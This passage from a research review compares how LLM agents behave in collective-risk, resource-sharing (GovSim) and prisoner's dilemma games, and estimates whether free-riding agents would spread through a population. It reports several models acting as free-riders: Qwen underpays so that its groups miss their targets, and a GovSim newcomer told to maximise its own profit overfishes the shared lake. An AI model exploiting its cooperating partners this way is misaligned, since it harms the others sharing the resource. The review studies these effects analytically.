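Four models paid even when the risk was zero and paying could not benefit anyone. All except Grok paid roughly an equal share at every positive risk level. Huynh and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which people played by the same rules. Half of the human groups succeeded when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%.

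When asked which of two plans would earn more at a given risk, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly, but in the game they paid about the same at high and low risk. Claude and Gemini paid almost nothing at zero risk when the prompt said that only the player's own cash mattered, so their cooperation at zero risk depended on the wording of the prompt.

The title overstates the result, because most models did react to their partners. For all except Grok, the type of scripted partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in payments, while risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. But the models reacted poorly. Qwen paid more when its partners paid nothing and kept paying after the target was out of reach, which would reward a group of free-riders instead of deterring them.

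### Single newcomers in the collective-risk game

Qwen also behaved like a mild free-rider. It usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so the group would miss the target if the other agents gave only their equal shares. Six Gemini agents reached the target in all 60 games across three risk levels, but five Gemini agents with one Qwen agent did so in only 11 of 30.

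Huynh and colleagues used payoffs from such games to calculate whether a single agent would take over a population running on another model. The table shows the results for one Qwen agent among Gemini agents. The neutral benchmark is 17% in a population of 6 and 3.3% in a population of 30.

| Risk | Qwen earns | Its Gemini groupmates earn | Gemini agents in all-Gemini groups earn | Takes over 6 agents | Takes over 30 agents |
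|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.3 | 18.7 | 20.0 | 60% | 12% |
| 50% | 14.4 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 48% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 9.5 | 9.2 | 20.0 | 26% | under 0.1% |

Gemini resists Qwen at moderate and high risk because Qwen makes its own group fail, not because Gemini detects or punishes it. This failure puts Qwen at a disadvantage only when the population contains other groups.

A cleverer free-rider would do no better against players that always pay exactly 20. It must either pay 20 or let the group miss the target, in which case it keeps at most 40(1 − p) on average, which is 4 when the risk p is 90% and 36 when it is 10%. A population of such players therefore resists any lone free-rider at high risk but not at low risk. Gemini's agents may be easier to exploit, since they paid slightly more than 2 per round alongside players who paid nothing. A free-rider could profit if they made up for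 its missing payments. Huynh and colleagues could have tested this by putting one scripted free-rider among five copies of a model, but they did not.

Claude's groups contributed slightly more than necessary, so they could make up for a Qwen agent's missing contribution. At a risk of 90%, a lone Qwen agent in a group of Claude agents earned 20.8, while Claude agents in all-Claude groups earned 18.9. Qwen had almost no chance of taking over a population of 30, because groups with several Qwen agents often failed. But based on the published payoffs, Qwen would spread to about a fifth of a large population and stay there.

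Grok's agents overpaid the most, and a newcomer running on any of the other four models was almost certain to replace them. When the risk was 90%, one GPT-5.6 Luna agent among five Grok agents earned 30.6, while the Grok agents earned 5.8.

These takeover probabilities come from only ten games for each mix of models and risk level. They also assume very strong selection. Huynh and colleagues set β to 1 with payoffs of up to 40, which is equivalent to a β of 40 with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, as in the work of Willis, Zhao and colleagues.

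### When a greedy newcomer joins

The most direct test of a greedy newcomer comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In one of its three scenarios, agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The remaining fish double each month up to that limit, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, fishing ends for good. Agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone caught and discuss it.

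Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents play for three months, then added a fifth that had not seen those months and was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of others. Across all three scenarios, the resource lasted the full 12 months in 33% of these runs, compared with 53% of their ordinary runs of five agents. The resource's average survival fell from 9.3 to 6.6 months, efficiency fell from 55% to 31%, and equality between agents fell from 94 to 72, on a scale where 100 is perfect equality.

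The survival rate fell only from 8 of 15 runs to 5 of 15, which could easily be chance (p = 0.46). The newcomer's greed may also not be the only cause. Adding a fifth agent to the lake lowers each agent's sustainable catch from 12.5 to 10 tons, and any newcomer would not know what the others had agreed. A newcomer with ordinary instructions would have been a useful control.

In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and then cut back after the others talked to it. Fixed strategies lack this defence. It works only if the free-rider can be persuaded, so it would fail against a program written to ignore the discussion.

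Without selection, such a test shows how much damage a free-rider does and whether the group can contain it, but not whether free-riders would spread. A newcomer that takes more than its share might be widely copied even if the lake survives. One that empties the lake might earn less than agents at other lakes and disappear from the population, as Qwen would among 30 Gemini agents. To find out, a tester would need to run several groups and compare the newcomer's total catch with that of agents in the other groups.

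No one seems to have published a repeat of the newcomer test on models from 2025 or 2026. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) added groups that mixed different models and found that high-performing models can influence lower-performing ones. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) varies the leaders' dispositions. In one set of runs, the resource survived every time when the leaders leaned altruistic and 90% of the time when they leaned competitive, a difference within the margin of error.

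### Why two-player results look better

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma without mistakes, a lone free-rider earned less than cooperators for all thirty combinations of model and prompt. This seems to conflict with the results for groups of 64. GPT-5.4 Mini was tested in both settings, so differences between models can't fully explain this. In the prisoner's dilemma, its aggressive strategies earned 1.08 per round against cooperators, who earned 3.00 with each other. But its Selfish strategies made up 65% to 80% of the population in two of the three games with groups of 64.

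Group size explains a large part of the difference. When Willis, Zhao and colleagues increased the group size from 4 to 64 but kept the strategies, prompts and selection rule the same, efficiency in the public goods game fell from 65% to 4%. The kind of game matters too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator can withhold help from the free-rider alone. Even in groups of 4, it can't do this in the three common-good games, and Collective agents lost ground in two of them.

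The selection rule is a less likely cause. Willis and colleagues ran their two-player simulations without mutation until the whole population shared one disposition, whereas the group simulations had constant mutation and imitation. But the gap between small and large groups appeared at every selection strength, and two-player cooperation can survive mutation. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* reports that it persisted for 100 generations among 50 GPT-4o agents with mutating prompts, though its stability depended heavily on which agents were connected.

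Other differences could have helped free-riders in the group tests. Selfish strategies written by one model could exploit cooperative ones written by another, whereas each two-player population used a single model. The group games lasted 20 rounds and players knew it, so defecting at the end was worth more than in the 1,000-round matches of the newer two-player studies. The group prompts asked for "selfish" strategies instead of "aggressive" ones, and a model may write a more effective free-rider when the prompt doesn't suggest hostility.

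The two studies of group games also seem to disagree about size because they varied different things. Willis, Zhao and colleagues increased the number of players who share a good, which harmed cooperation. Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six and added more groups, which protected it. Huynh and colleagues also cite work by Celiktemel and colleagues in which evolving prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individuals, but stayed cooperative when it acted on whole groups.
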